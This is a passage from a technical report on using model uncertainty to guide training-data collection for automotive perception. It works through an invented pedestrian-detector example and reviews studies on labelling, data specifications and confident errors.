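| Machine-learning experts | Data scientists | Uncertain cases in groups, with scores, each ensemble member's output, the model version and the recording conditions; some random cases for comparison |
| Data scientists | Domain experts | The cases without the model's answers, numbered labelling instructions, the purpose of the labels and a "cannot tell" option |
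| Data scientists | Safety engineers | A plain description of each group, how common it is on the road and what errors the model makes there |
| Safety engineers | Data scientists | A hazard ranking with reasons |
| Data scientists | Field and simulation teams | A data specification |
| Data scientists | Machine-learning experts | The new data, with the source of each example, the version of the instructions and any requirements still unmet |
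| Machine-learning experts | Everyone above | The change in errors for each group, including groups that did not improve |

### Looking for what the cases share

Data scientists need the random cases because a feature that is common among uncertain cases may be common everywhere. In the invented example, suppose the machine-learning experts provide the 300 most uncertain rainy-night frames and 300 random ones from the same conditions. Wet, shiny roads appear in 90% of both sets, so they don't explain why the model is more uncertain about some frames than others. Umbrellas appear in 40% of the uncertain frames but only 10% of the random ones, so they are worth investigating.

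Some features that uncertain cases share have no everyday name. The National Academies committee wants tools that describe how data vary at several levels, from the meaning of a scene, such as the presence of an umbrella, down to the raw signal, such as low contrast in the bottom third of the image. Data scientists who search only the recording conditions and object labels will miss signal-level features, so they should look at the frames as well.

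### Finding out why the model is unsure

New examples help only if the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of examples. The table gives a test and an action for each of four common causes.

| Cause | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the operating domain | Compare the recording conditions with the written operating domain | Restrict use, or extend the domain and collect data for it |
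| Inconsistent labels | Experts relabel similar training frames without seeing the old labels; they agree with each other, but the old labels conflict | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
| Ambiguous input | Experts disagree or answer "cannot tell", even with plenty of time | Use a better sensor or add another type of input |
| Missing data | Experts agree easily, but the ensemble members disagree or the training set has few similar frames | Collect more examples |

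Running the tests in this order makes sense because checking the operating domain requires only the recording conditions, and collecting more examples of something that annotators label inconsistently helps little.

Suppose 30 of the 300 frames in the example show snow, which the company's operating domain excludes. Another 60 show people pushing e-scooters. Annotators had labelled some of these people as pedestrians but not others, so the detector learned from contradictory examples. In 70 frames, a smear covers the lens and the experts cannot tell what is behind it. The remaining 140 are clear to any human viewer, and most show people with umbrellas or hoods. More than half of the frames therefore need something other than new examples.

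Written rules can settle the e-scooter problem. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) classifies a person pushing a scooter as a pedestrian and a person riding one as a rider, a distinction that matters for the car because riders move faster. Conflicts over classes seem to do more damage than imprecise bounding boxes. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that hundreds of annotators had read the same specification differently, so one type of object had different classes in different images. The interviewee's team considered this a bigger problem than boxes that were a few pixels off.

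Experts test for ambiguity by checking whether they can identify a shape themselves. If they cannot identify it in a single frame but can when they watch the two seconds around it, the detector may only need several frames at once, which requires no new hardware. To test for missing data, they also count the similar frames in the training set, because ensemble members can all output 0.5 for an unfamiliar input.

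Practitioners also report difficulty detecting when a vehicle has left its operating domain, according to *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023).

### More examples or more measurements

Developers can respond to uncertainty by labelling more examples or by measuring more about each one. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, turn this choice into a procedure called ALMA. It takes one new case at a time and assumes that the types of measurement, or modalities, are in order of cost:

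1. Take the cheapest measurement and use conformal prediction to list the labels that remain plausible.
2. If the list has only one label, accept it.
3. Otherwise, compare the model's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about the case.
4. If the epistemic uncertainty is at least as large, label more examples like this one and retrain.
5. If the aleatoric uncertainty is larger, take the next measurement.
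6. Repeat until one label remains. If the measurements run out first, give no answer.

The argument for step 5 comes from information theory. If H is entropy, y is the label and I is mutual information, then:

H(y | old and new measurements) = H(y | old measurements) − I(y; new measurement | old measurements)

A new measurement reduces the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data by exactly the amount of information it adds about the label. This amount, called mutual information, can be zero but is never negative, so a new measurement cannot increase that uncertainty.

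For step 4, Hoarau and colleagues use an approximation. Let Θᵢ be the probability of label i according to a randomly chosen plausible model, and let pᵢ be its average:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ ½ · Σ Var(Θᵢ)/pᵢ

If the variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so is the epistemic uncertainty. Doubling the relevant data then halves that uncertainty.

Experiments on ten classes of insects show how much the type of measurement can matter. A model that used DNA reached 84.5% accuracy with 1,000 training examples, while one that used photographs and the place of capture reached 59.0% with 20,000. The DNA model gave a single-label answer for 2,353 of 4,000 test insects, and 97.8% of those answers were right. The other model gave a single-label answer for only 327.

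In hospital records, the value of an extra test depended on the disease. From basic information such as age, weight and blood pressure, the model detected none of the *E. coli* infections. Adding blood tests raised the share detected to 2%, and adding microbiological cultures raised it to 40%. For hypertension, the three figures were 21%, 30% and 27%, so adding cultures did not help. The task was difficult, and the best accuracy was about 50%.

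These experiments show that both routes can work, but they are weaker evidence for the rule that chooses between them. Hoarau and colleagues trained their models on random samples of increasing size instead of using ALMA to select examples and measurements at each step. The rule also compares the two uncertainties directly, which assumes that the model estimates both on the same scale.

Heiss and colleagues question that assumption because developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size without considering how much the ensemble members will disagree. There is therefore no reason to expect the right amount of disagreement. Calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as JUCAL does, can reverse the decision.

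Suppose the four members of an ensemble estimate the probability of a pedestrian at 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.12 bits, so the next step under ALMA would be to take another measurement. If the members disagree too little and calibration corrects this by tripling the distance of their logits from the mean, the probabilities become about 0.93 and 0.07. The aleatoric uncertainty falls to 0.38 bits and the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.62 bits, so the next step would be to collect more examples rather than another measurement.

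Heiss and colleagues give a clear example of when to collect another measurement. Their model predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Adding location explains much of why only some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time, which adding a million more houses without locations would not do.

Unlike a doctor, who can order a scan for one patient, the hypothetical company cannot add a thermal camera to a car each time it meets a difficult frame. It has to decide for the smeared frames as a group. It could fit thermal cameras to a few cars, record 200 such scenes, and ask annotators to label them with and without the thermal image. If the annotators still cannot tell what is there with the thermal image, the camera is probably not worth buying. Even if the thermal image helps, a small lens wiper might be a better purchase.

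### Getting labels from experts

When experts have to label difficult cases, developers need to know how far the experts agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two experts agree on 90% of cases. If each marks 40% of the cases as positive, chance agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.79. If each marks only 5% as positive, they never agree on a positive case, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is slightly below zero.

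Google has built a labelling loop around this measure for finding advertisements that break its rules. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how it works:

1. Give a large language model a description of the unwanted content, such as a definition of clickbait, and have it label a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. Sort the ads it labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and do the same separately for those it labelled benign.
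3. Find clickbait clusters that overlap with benign ones.
4. In each overlap, find pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
5. Send these confusable pairs to human experts. If there are too many, give priority to pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
6. Divide the experts' labels at random into a set for fine-tuning the model and a set for evaluating it.
7. Fine-tune the model and repeat the process until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

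The loop treats different answers to nearly identical ads as a sign of confusion, so it does not need an uncertainty score. These pairs of ads lie near the boundary between the two labels, and drawing them from many overlaps keeps the batch varied. The loop also raises the share of clickbait, the rare class, from fewer than 1% of ads in production traffic to about 40% of the examples in the final expert-labelled sets.

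Krause and Chang tested the loop on two tasks with two small models, of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The loop ran for six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, roughly 95% of them benign. The table shows each model's kappa with the experts.

| Model | Task | Crowdsourced labels | Expert labels from the loop |
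|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with far fewer labels, and the larger one improved by 55% to 65%. Neither model came close to the agreement among the experts, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

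The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger models in production, not to these tests. Krause and Chang report reductions of "up to four orders of magnitude" for those models but don't give the dataset sizes or scores. In the tests, the loop used about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, down from 100,000, so the reductions were about 220-fold and 400-fold. Including the examples kept for evaluation, they were roughly 150-fold and 250-fold. The tests are good evidence that a few hundred labels can sometimes replace 100,000, but not that developers should expect to divide their own labelling budget by 10,000.

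The test also changed both who labeled the ads and how the ads were selected. The crowdsourced labels had a kappa with the experts of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so some of the gain must come from better labels, and some may come from better selection. Training on a few hundred random ads with expert labels would have separated the two effects. Krause and Chang say they need a label kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, although the larger model improved on the harder task with labels at 0.78.

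The experts' labels are expensive because two experts rated each example, but this is easier to afford for 450 examples than for 100,000. The invented company could use the same approach for its 140 clear but uncertain frames by pairing each with a very similar frame for which the detector gave the opposite answer.

### Ranking the groups by hazard

Safety engineers usually rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the severity of the harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* notes that rough categories, such as "unlikely" and "very severe", are usually enough to set priorities. For each learned component, engineers can ask how an output might be wrong and what hazard could follow. They can also start from a known accident and work back to the errors that might have caused it.

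To do this, they need more than an error rate from the data scientists. Missing a pedestrian with an umbrella is very dangerous at 50 km/h on an unlit road and much less so at walking pace in a car park. In the invented example, these two groups could be at opposite ends of the ranking even with the same 20% error rate.

The engineers may also decide that more data is the wrong remedy. Safety depends on the whole system, so a more accurate model is only one way to improve it. *Safety* cites an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve may improve safety more. For the hypothetical car, the equivalent could be driving more slowly in heavy rain, which the company could introduce before collecting any new frames.

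### Writing the data specification

Requests for new data are often too vague to act on. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) report on ten interviews with people who develop machine learning for critical systems, mostly for vehicles. One interviewee's team had to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Six of the ten said requirements for variety or criteria for completeness were missing.

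Peng and colleagues describe a way to write such requirements for labelling, much of which also suits data collection. The teams first work together to fill in a card covering the purpose, the operating conditions and sampling plan, legal limits, tools and classes, quality checks, and ownership of the rules. They then write separate rules, each with a trigger, an action, a reason and a test of whether the annotator followed the rule. One rule tells annotators to ignore a person's reflection in a shop window, because reflections cause false braking.

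Their worked example, for emergency braking in cities, requires at least 15% of road users to be on e-scooters, 10% in wheelchairs and 5% children, among other minimums. The labels must include more than 99% of road users, and a quality team audits 10% of each week's 1,000 frames.

That audit may be too small for its purpose. Even if it finds no missed road users, it has to cover about 300 to show with 95% confidence that the labels include more than 99% of them. A hundred frames probably won't contain that many if they show a rainy suburb at night, though they may well if they show a busy city centre.

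The table below is a sample specification for the invented company. After the guided round, the company has about 1,200 labelled rainy-night frames and an estimated error rate of 11% on rainy nights. The next round has the usual budget of 2,000 labels.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer missed pedestrians on rainy nights; target error rate of 9% or lower |
| Amount | 1,200 frames for training and 400 for testing |
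| Places | At least five towns; 500 training frames from shopping streets, 400 from residential streets and 300 from roads outside towns |
| Lighting | At least 300 training frames each with street lamps, with headlights only and with glare from oncoming cars |
| Rain | At least 300 training frames each below 2.5 mm an hour, from 2.5 to 10 mm, and above 10 mm |
| Pedestrians | 900 training frames with pedestrians and 300 without; at least 200 with umbrellas, 150 with hoods or capes, 100 with children, 50 with wheelchair users and 200 with someone partly hidden |
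| Combinations | At least 50 umbrella frames in each type of lighting |
| Variety | No more than 20 frames per drive, at least five seconds apart |
| Test data | Separate drives on streets that do not appear in the training data |
| Exclusions | Snow, and frames in which two annotators cannot tell whether a person is present |
| Labels | Version 2.0 of the instructions; a second annotator for one frame in eight |
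| Owner | One named data scientist, who approves every change |

Doubling the number of labelled frames from 1,200 to 2,400 should cut the error rate from 11% to about 9% if each doubling still removes a fifth of the errors. The training and test frames use 1,600 of the 2,000 labels, second opinions on one frame in eight use another 200, and random frames from the whole pool use the last 200.

A frame can count towards several quotas. Without the rule about combinations, the other quotas could be met with every umbrella under a street lamp, and the detector could learn to rely on the lamp. The 300 frames without pedestrians should include bins, posts and reflections, or the detector may learn to mistake wet shadows for people. The company should also count the unreadable frames it leaves out of training, because a large number of them would suggest a sensor problem.

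The first version of a data specification will be wrong somewhere. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn and colleagues advise practitioners to accept that a specification can only emerge iteratively. If the field team finds that hardly anyone walks outside towns in heavy rain, the data scientists should reconsider the quota for such scenes instead of letting the team quietly fill it with easier ones.

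### Gathering the data

In a field campaign, the company sends out its own cars. It can control the route and timing, but it has to wait for rain. The invented specification requires at least 60 drives for training and 20 for testing, which would take ten weeks with four cars and two suitable nights a week. Some of the quotas, such as those for scenes with a child in the car's path on a wet night, are unsafe to meet on public roads, so the company would stage those scenes with dummies on a closed track. The National Academies committee notes that safe collection may require specialised test ranges or detailed simulations.

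Cars that customers already drive cover far more ground. They cannot save everything, so software in the vehicle has to decide which moments to keep. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe several kinds of trigger for this:

- Rule-based triggers respond to simple signals, such as wipers on after sunset.
- Semantic triggers respond to content, such as an umbrella that another model recognises.
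- Error-based triggers respond when something differs from what the system expected.
- Dataset-specific triggers compare the new moment with the data already collected and favour what is missing.

An uncertainty score can also trigger data collection, but it should not be the only trigger, because it misses errors the model makes confidently. An error-based trigger can catch some of these. For example, if a driver brakes hard while the detector finds nothing on the road, the car can save the preceding seconds of data regardless of the uncertainty score.

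*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla collects new training data from customers' cars. The company installs a model trained on a seed dataset in shadow mode, where it makes predictions but does not control the car. More than 200 triggers detect discrepancies in the predicted position, speed and acceleration of nearby objects. The company labels the resulting data automatically, updates its tests, and retrains and evaluates the network before putting it back into shadow mode.

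Suppose the invented company has 1,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, with 1% of that time on rainy nights. That gives ten hours of relevant driving a day. If each car checks one frame a minute and saves a tenth of them, the fleet collects 60 frames a day and has 1,600 after about four weeks. The cars could also carry a list of unmet quotas and stop saving frames taken under street lamps once they have enough. However, the software has to run in the car, and an interviewee in Heyn and colleagues' study of training data and runtime monitors said that monitoring must use very little memory and computation.

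Simulation is the quickest way to fill a specific gap in the training data, such as a child behind a parked car in heavy rain. Practitioners value it for rare cases, and participants in a workshop on perception software held by Heyn and colleagues gave it more votes than planned experiments such as test drives. Reis and colleagues seem to disagree, rating the coverage of rare events as "limited" for real driving but "poor" for both simulation and generative AI.

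The two views concern different rare events. Someone who has already thought of a hazard can simulate it many times, but a simulator is much less likely to produce a hazard that nobody has imagined, and such hazards occur regularly on real roads. Simulation is also less accurate than real recordings, and Reis and colleagues rate generative AI lower still. The invented company could therefore use simulated children to meet part of a quota, but it should mark those frames as simulated. It should also keep the test set real, because testing on simulated frames may measure only how well the detector handles simulated conditions.

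Old recordings are a fourth source, and they cost nothing to collect. However, Reis and colleagues cite two problems from the standard ISO 8800: data become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear, and recordings from a different camera or mounting position may not match the current system.

### Where the handovers fail

Much of the evidence about failures comes from interviews, which are good at revealing what goes wrong but not how often. The studies also overlap. Habibullah and colleagues also interviewed 19 people at five companies, with several of the same researchers as *Automotive Perception Software Development*, so the two papers probably are not independent. Another team, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, drew two 2025 papers from one set of 19 interviews with people at six companies and four research institutes. *RE for AI in Practice* covers labelling requirements, and *Data Annotation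 Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* covers labelling errors.

Annotators often skip unusual cases to meet their quotas. This is the most worrying finding for guided collection because an uncertainty score selects many unusual cases, so the company may not get the labels it most wants. Gaps in the coverage of such cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One interviewee suggested bonuses for quality. Paying by the hour for difficult batches and counting "cannot tell" as a completed answer would also give annotators less reason to skip unusual cases.

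Information also gets lost between companies. A carmaker sets the requirements, a supplier interprets them, and the annotators may receive an incomplete or altered version. One machine-learning expert said annotators often remark that they could do better if they knew what the labels were for. A perception expert at an annotation company objected to 140-page guidelines, so adding more text won't necessarily help. A sentence stating the purpose of each batch, such as "the car must brake for these people", would be easy to add.

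Unrecorded changes to the labelling rules cause trouble. One interviewee's team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and it lost 15% of its labels for three-dimensional scans to version conflicts. In the invented example, relabelling people pushing e-scooters would achieve little if annotators still followed the old instructions for half of the next batch.

Cutting label checks to save money can also raise costs later. One interviewee reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of labels to 5%, and another that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Both figures are individual recollections rather than measurements, but it is plausible that correcting errors later costs more than preventing them.

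Data scientists sometimes can't get the uncertainty estimates they need to select frames. A carmaker may buy its detector from a supplier that treats the model's inner workings as a trade secret, as an interviewee in the study of runtime monitors described. The carmaker's data scientists then cannot compute ensemble disagreement or gradients, and may not even receive calibrated probabilities. A contract for a learned component should therefore include access to the outputs needed to select data. Even with access, people may not know how to interpret the numbers, as when another interviewee said of confidence, "But what can actually go wrong here?"

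Conventional purchasing makes this harder. Carmakers usually write down what they want and choose a supplier to deliver it, but a data specification changes after every round. One interviewee's company had passed over the cheapest supplier, and possibly the most accurate one, for one that it could work with and that would adapt without renegotiating the contract each time.

Reporting results back to the other teams is also easy to neglect. A quality expert at an annotation company called the lack of feedback the most striking gap in the process, because teams cannot adjust during the work and repeat their mistakes. In the invented example, the field team needs to know that the umbrella frames reduced errors while the glare frames made no difference. Otherwise, it will spend the next ten weeks of rain collecting both.

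## When uncertainty points to the wrong data

Everything after the scoring step depends on the list of uncertain cases. If a group of errors never appears on that list, data scientists can't work out what the errors have in common. Other cases appear on the list but cannot improve the model, so labelling them wastes effort. A single batch can have both problems.

### Errors that never reach the list

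A confident error is a wrong output to which the model gives a low uncertainty score. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown, so colour alone separates them. The classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Some labelled photographs of white dogs would probably correct it, but ranking the pool by uncertainty puts those photographs near the bottom.

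Training labels normally give one answer a probability of 1, and Aravantinos and Schlicht note that matching such labels pushes a network towards overconfidence. Unfamiliar inputs can make this worse. In a simple classifier whose logit grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary, an input with a probability of 0.95 would get 0.997 at twice the distance, even with no training examples nearby. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reports that image classifiers often make high-confidence predictions on data unlike their training data. Other models drift towards equal probabilities on such data, so developers have to test how their own model behaves.

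Rescaling the uncertainties doesn't help, since it keeps their order. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) predicted the formation energy of materials and found that multiplying the uncertainties by a correction factor left the active learning results almost unchanged.

Disagreement in an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all the members make with similar confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so the models disagreed on at least 89% of the questions that the vote got wrong. Disagreement would have flagged most of these errors, though often only weakly.

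Those were 15 different models, and copies of one network can be much more alike. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that process data such as road maps and molecules. When an ensemble of five estimated traffic speeds on a road network, its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at places that had training data, which is the opposite of what someone collecting data needs. The ensembles did better on the other datasets, but their members still tended to make very similar predictions, and using ten members instead of five changed little.

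Ensembles are still the best general method available. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the de facto gold standard, although their lead narrows once their members are well calibrated. *RADMI* (2026) compared uncertainty maps with the pixels that a model got wrong. An ensemble's uncertainty correlated with the errors at 0.72, compared with 0.49 for a single model's entropy. Even with a correlation of 0.72, an ensemble can still be confident about many of the pixels it gets wrong.

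Developers can check how similar an ensemble's members are with a measure from *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025). It is the share of comparisons, across all pairs of members and all test examples, in which both members give the same wrong answer. Suppose each member of an ensemble for the invented pedestrian detector is wrong on 2.18% of frames. The share would be about 0.05% if the members erred independently and 2.18% if they were identical. A share of 2% would mean that the ensemble adds almost nothing to a single model.

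Networks also make confident errors when their features leave out whatever makes a new object different. The National Academies committee calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. If a new object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it like a familiar one. In the invented example, if every pedestrian in the training frames is upright, the detector could mistake a person lying on a wet road for a bin bag. If all the ensemble members learned similar features, they would agree on the mistake.

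### Measuring what the score misses

Aravantinos and Schlicht imagine two detectors that both recognise a pedestrian but report different uncertainties, and ask how to tell which estimate is better. There is no true value to compare them with. Running a network again gives the same output, and sampling variants of the network only produces more unverified outputs. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore prefer to judge an uncertainty estimate by its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it detects.

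The same test measures how many errors guided selection would miss:

1. Draw frames at random from the pool and keep them out of training.
2. Label them and find the detector's errors.
3. Count the errors with scores high enough for selection.

In the invented example, the company could flag the most uncertain tenth of the pool, which is 20,000 frames, or ten rounds of labelling. If the sample contains 100 errors and the score flags 70 of them, selection misses the other 30. A random score would flag about ten of them, so developers should always report the share of frames flagged along with the share of errors flagged.

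With an error rate of 2.18%, the company needs about 4,600 random frames to find 100 errors. On rainy nights alone, where the rate is 20%, 500 frames are enough. Even 100 errors give only a rough estimate. If 70 of the 100 are flagged, the true share could plausibly be between about 60% and 78%. The company can't use its existing training frames instead, because the detector has already learned their labels and will be unusually confident about them.

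The company also needs a separate result for each type of error. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are false alarms, of which the score flags 54, and 40 are missed pedestrians, of which it flags 16. The score then finds 70% of all errors but only 40% of the more dangerous ones. A random sample may contain very few of the worst errors, so Sicking and colleagues recommend choosing additional test data from safety-critical situations and from the edges of the training data.

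The result depends heavily on which uncertainty score developers use. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and measured the share of errors that fell within the top 10% of cases ranked by each score. In all 40 settings, ranking by disagreement alone caught a smaller share of errors than ranking by entropy, with gaps of 13 to 65 percentage points. The simulations used normally distributed noise and no trained models, so the size of the gap may differ for real detectors.

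The company should expect some gap, though, because disagreement ignores the members' individual uncertainty and so misses errors on ambiguous frames, such as those with a smeared lens. Those misses do little harm to data collection, because labelling the frames would teach the model little. The company should therefore check which of the 30 missed errors are on frames that a person can label easily. If 20 are, new data might fix those 20, but the score would not lead anyone to collect it.

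### High scores that teach nothing

The opposite failure is a batch full of examples that the model cannot learn from. The best-known demonstration is *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. The experiments covered four datasets and five models, with starting sets of 5% to 50% of the pool. The guided methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

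To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it assigned to each example's right answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout. The team inspected random samples of these examples and found recognisable groups. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture or use outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Others had several right answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" for a shelf with many objects. The guided methods selected many of these examples in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran low.

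When the team removed half the pool, targeting mainly the hard examples, guided selection needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth even less. This is good evidence that the hard examples caused much of guided selection's poor performance, but they can't explain all of the improvement, because they made up at most 30% of the pool and the team must have removed other examples too. Developers cannot copy the procedure directly, because it requires labels for the entire pool.

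Whether an example is learnable depends on the model. The 2021 models could not read text in pictures, but many newer ones can, so some of those questions would now be useful training examples. Developers should set hard examples aside and try them again after changing the model, especially in a safety-critical system, where the hard examples may include the most dangerous situations.

More recent research has looked for ways to handle such examples during active learning. *Smart Cuts* (2025) uses the same kind of training record to remove hard-to-learn examples while selecting data for a model that finds security flaws in code. The invented company could check its labelled frames in a similar way. Suppose that, after training, the detector still gives the assigned label a probability below 0.25 on 30% of the guided frames but only 2% of the random ones. Experts should then examine the guided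 frames for wrong labels, ambiguity and anything the detector cannot represent.

Selecting uncertain examples risks collecting more wrong labels, because labellers make more mistakes on them (*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, 2025). If labellers get 2% of ordinary frames wrong but 10% of uncertain ones, a batch of 2,000 uncertain frames would contain about 200 wrong labels, compared with about 40 in a random batch of the same size. The model may then stay uncertain about similar frames and select more of them. To limit the effect of noisy labels, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) measures disagreement only among models that perform well.

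The usual advice for avoiding ambiguous examples is to rank by epistemic uncertainty, but recent results are mixed. In the benchmark that accompanies *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, selecting by total uncertainty consistently yielded better training data than selecting by epistemic uncertainty, possibly because aleatoric uncertainty is high near decision boundaries, where labels are useful. The gap was large on one of the datasets and less clear on CIFAR-10, whose images contain little ambiguity.

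*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that selection worked best when the score measured disagreement about which label is most likely. If four ensemble members give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, all four still rank "pedestrian" as most likely, so labeling the example will probably add little.

Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty might select the wrong examples. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. This let the researchers calculate how much worse the model did on each image than the best possible predictor would, which is the error that mutual information is meant to estimate. They selected the images where this error was largest. On seven image classification datasets, with one label per training image, the resulting accuracy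 ranged from 7.4% below random selection to 0.5% above it. The method beat random selection when the task was estimating people's ages from photographs, but on both tasks selecting by ordinary scores such as entropy generally worked better.

This happens because the model's error at one input is a weak indicator of how much labeling that input would improve the model elsewhere. EPIG is meant to address this problem.

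Uncertain examples can also be irrelevant to the developers' goal. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) tested ways of predicting which molecules astronomers would detect in a cloud of interstellar gas. None of the 29 molecules they later detected was in the top tenth by uncertainty, and 22 were in the bottom quarter. The uncertainty estimates were highest for large, chemically unfamiliar molecules. Data on these might have improved the model, so the estimates weren't at fault, but these molecules were the least likely to be detectable.

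Selecting data for diversity instead of uncertainty does not always solve the problem. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) includes two artificial datasets designed to expose the weaknesses of each approach. Entropy, margin and BALD did badly on one, while core-set selection and TypiClust fell behind on the other.

### How a gap keeps itself open

Both failures can be self-reinforcing. If the detector is confidently wrong about a group of people, uncertainty sampling selects none of their examples for labeling, so the detector learns nothing about them and stays confident.

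Suppose, in the invented example, that people lying or crouching in the road appear in 0.1% of frames, which is about 20 frames in the starting set and 200 in the pool. Ten rounds of random labelling would add about 20 more to the training set. Ten rounds of guided labelling would add none if the detector confidently classified all these frames as empty road. Because the training set would double from 20,000 frames to 40,000, the group's share of it would fall by half under guided labelling, whereas random labelling would keep it at about 0.1%. This could happen even if the overall error rate improved every round.

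A detector that confidently misses people lying down may become uncertain about them after training on other frames, such as those of children crouching beside parked cars, because the new labels can change its features. But developers can't count on this, and they may not notice the gap if they test on frames from batches chosen by uncertainty, since those batches will also lack people lying down.

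Karamcheti and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" caused by unlearnable examples. Diversity-based methods select these hard examples because they look different from the labelled ones, the model fails to learn useful features from them, and so the methods keep selecting more.

Collecting more data where the model is uncertain cannot break either loop, so some of the data has to come from a source that does not depend on the model's uncertainty.

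### Looking where the score is low

**Random audits** are the simplest such source, and the only one of those described here that also gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the score misses. Their weakness is the amount of reviewing they require. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that looks for web pages containing hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of pages. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, reviewers have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed. They also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

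Sampling within a condition where errors are common, such as rainy nights in the invented example, makes an audit cheaper.

**Paying people to find confident errors** can work better when the errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. At first, workers had to wait for a person to check each page and couldn't tell how they were doing. When the system began showing the classifier's answer immediately, many submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The final version, after several attempts, had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more when the classifier was more confident, up to 50 cents a page.

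The baseline was a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels, which finds more errors than a plain random sample. Reviewers found classifier errors in 16% of the sampled pages for adult content and 9% for hate speech, compared with 25% and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

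A model trained on some of the errors the workers found could classify others well, but did poorly on errors from the random sample. The workers had therefore found whole areas that the classifier got wrong, different from those that ordinary checks revealed. However, the submissions don't show how common such pages are, and Attenberg and colleagues warn that training on too many extreme mistakes can damage a model.

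Others have since varied the idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* shows workers a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and challenges them to come up with an example that contradicts it. Google invited the public in 2021 to search a large image collection for pictures that models confidently misclassify, according to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels*. The invented company could pay its staff to walk across a closed track on a wet night, in any clothing and posture they liked, and give them a bonus that rises with the detector's confidence that nobody is there.

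**A guided search through confident predictions** needs less imagination from people. Lakkaraju and colleagues take all the cases that the model confidently assigns to the class where a mistake would be most costly. For a car, that class would be "no pedestrian". An algorithm sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and a person labels one case from each group. After that, the next label goes to the group with the highest value of:

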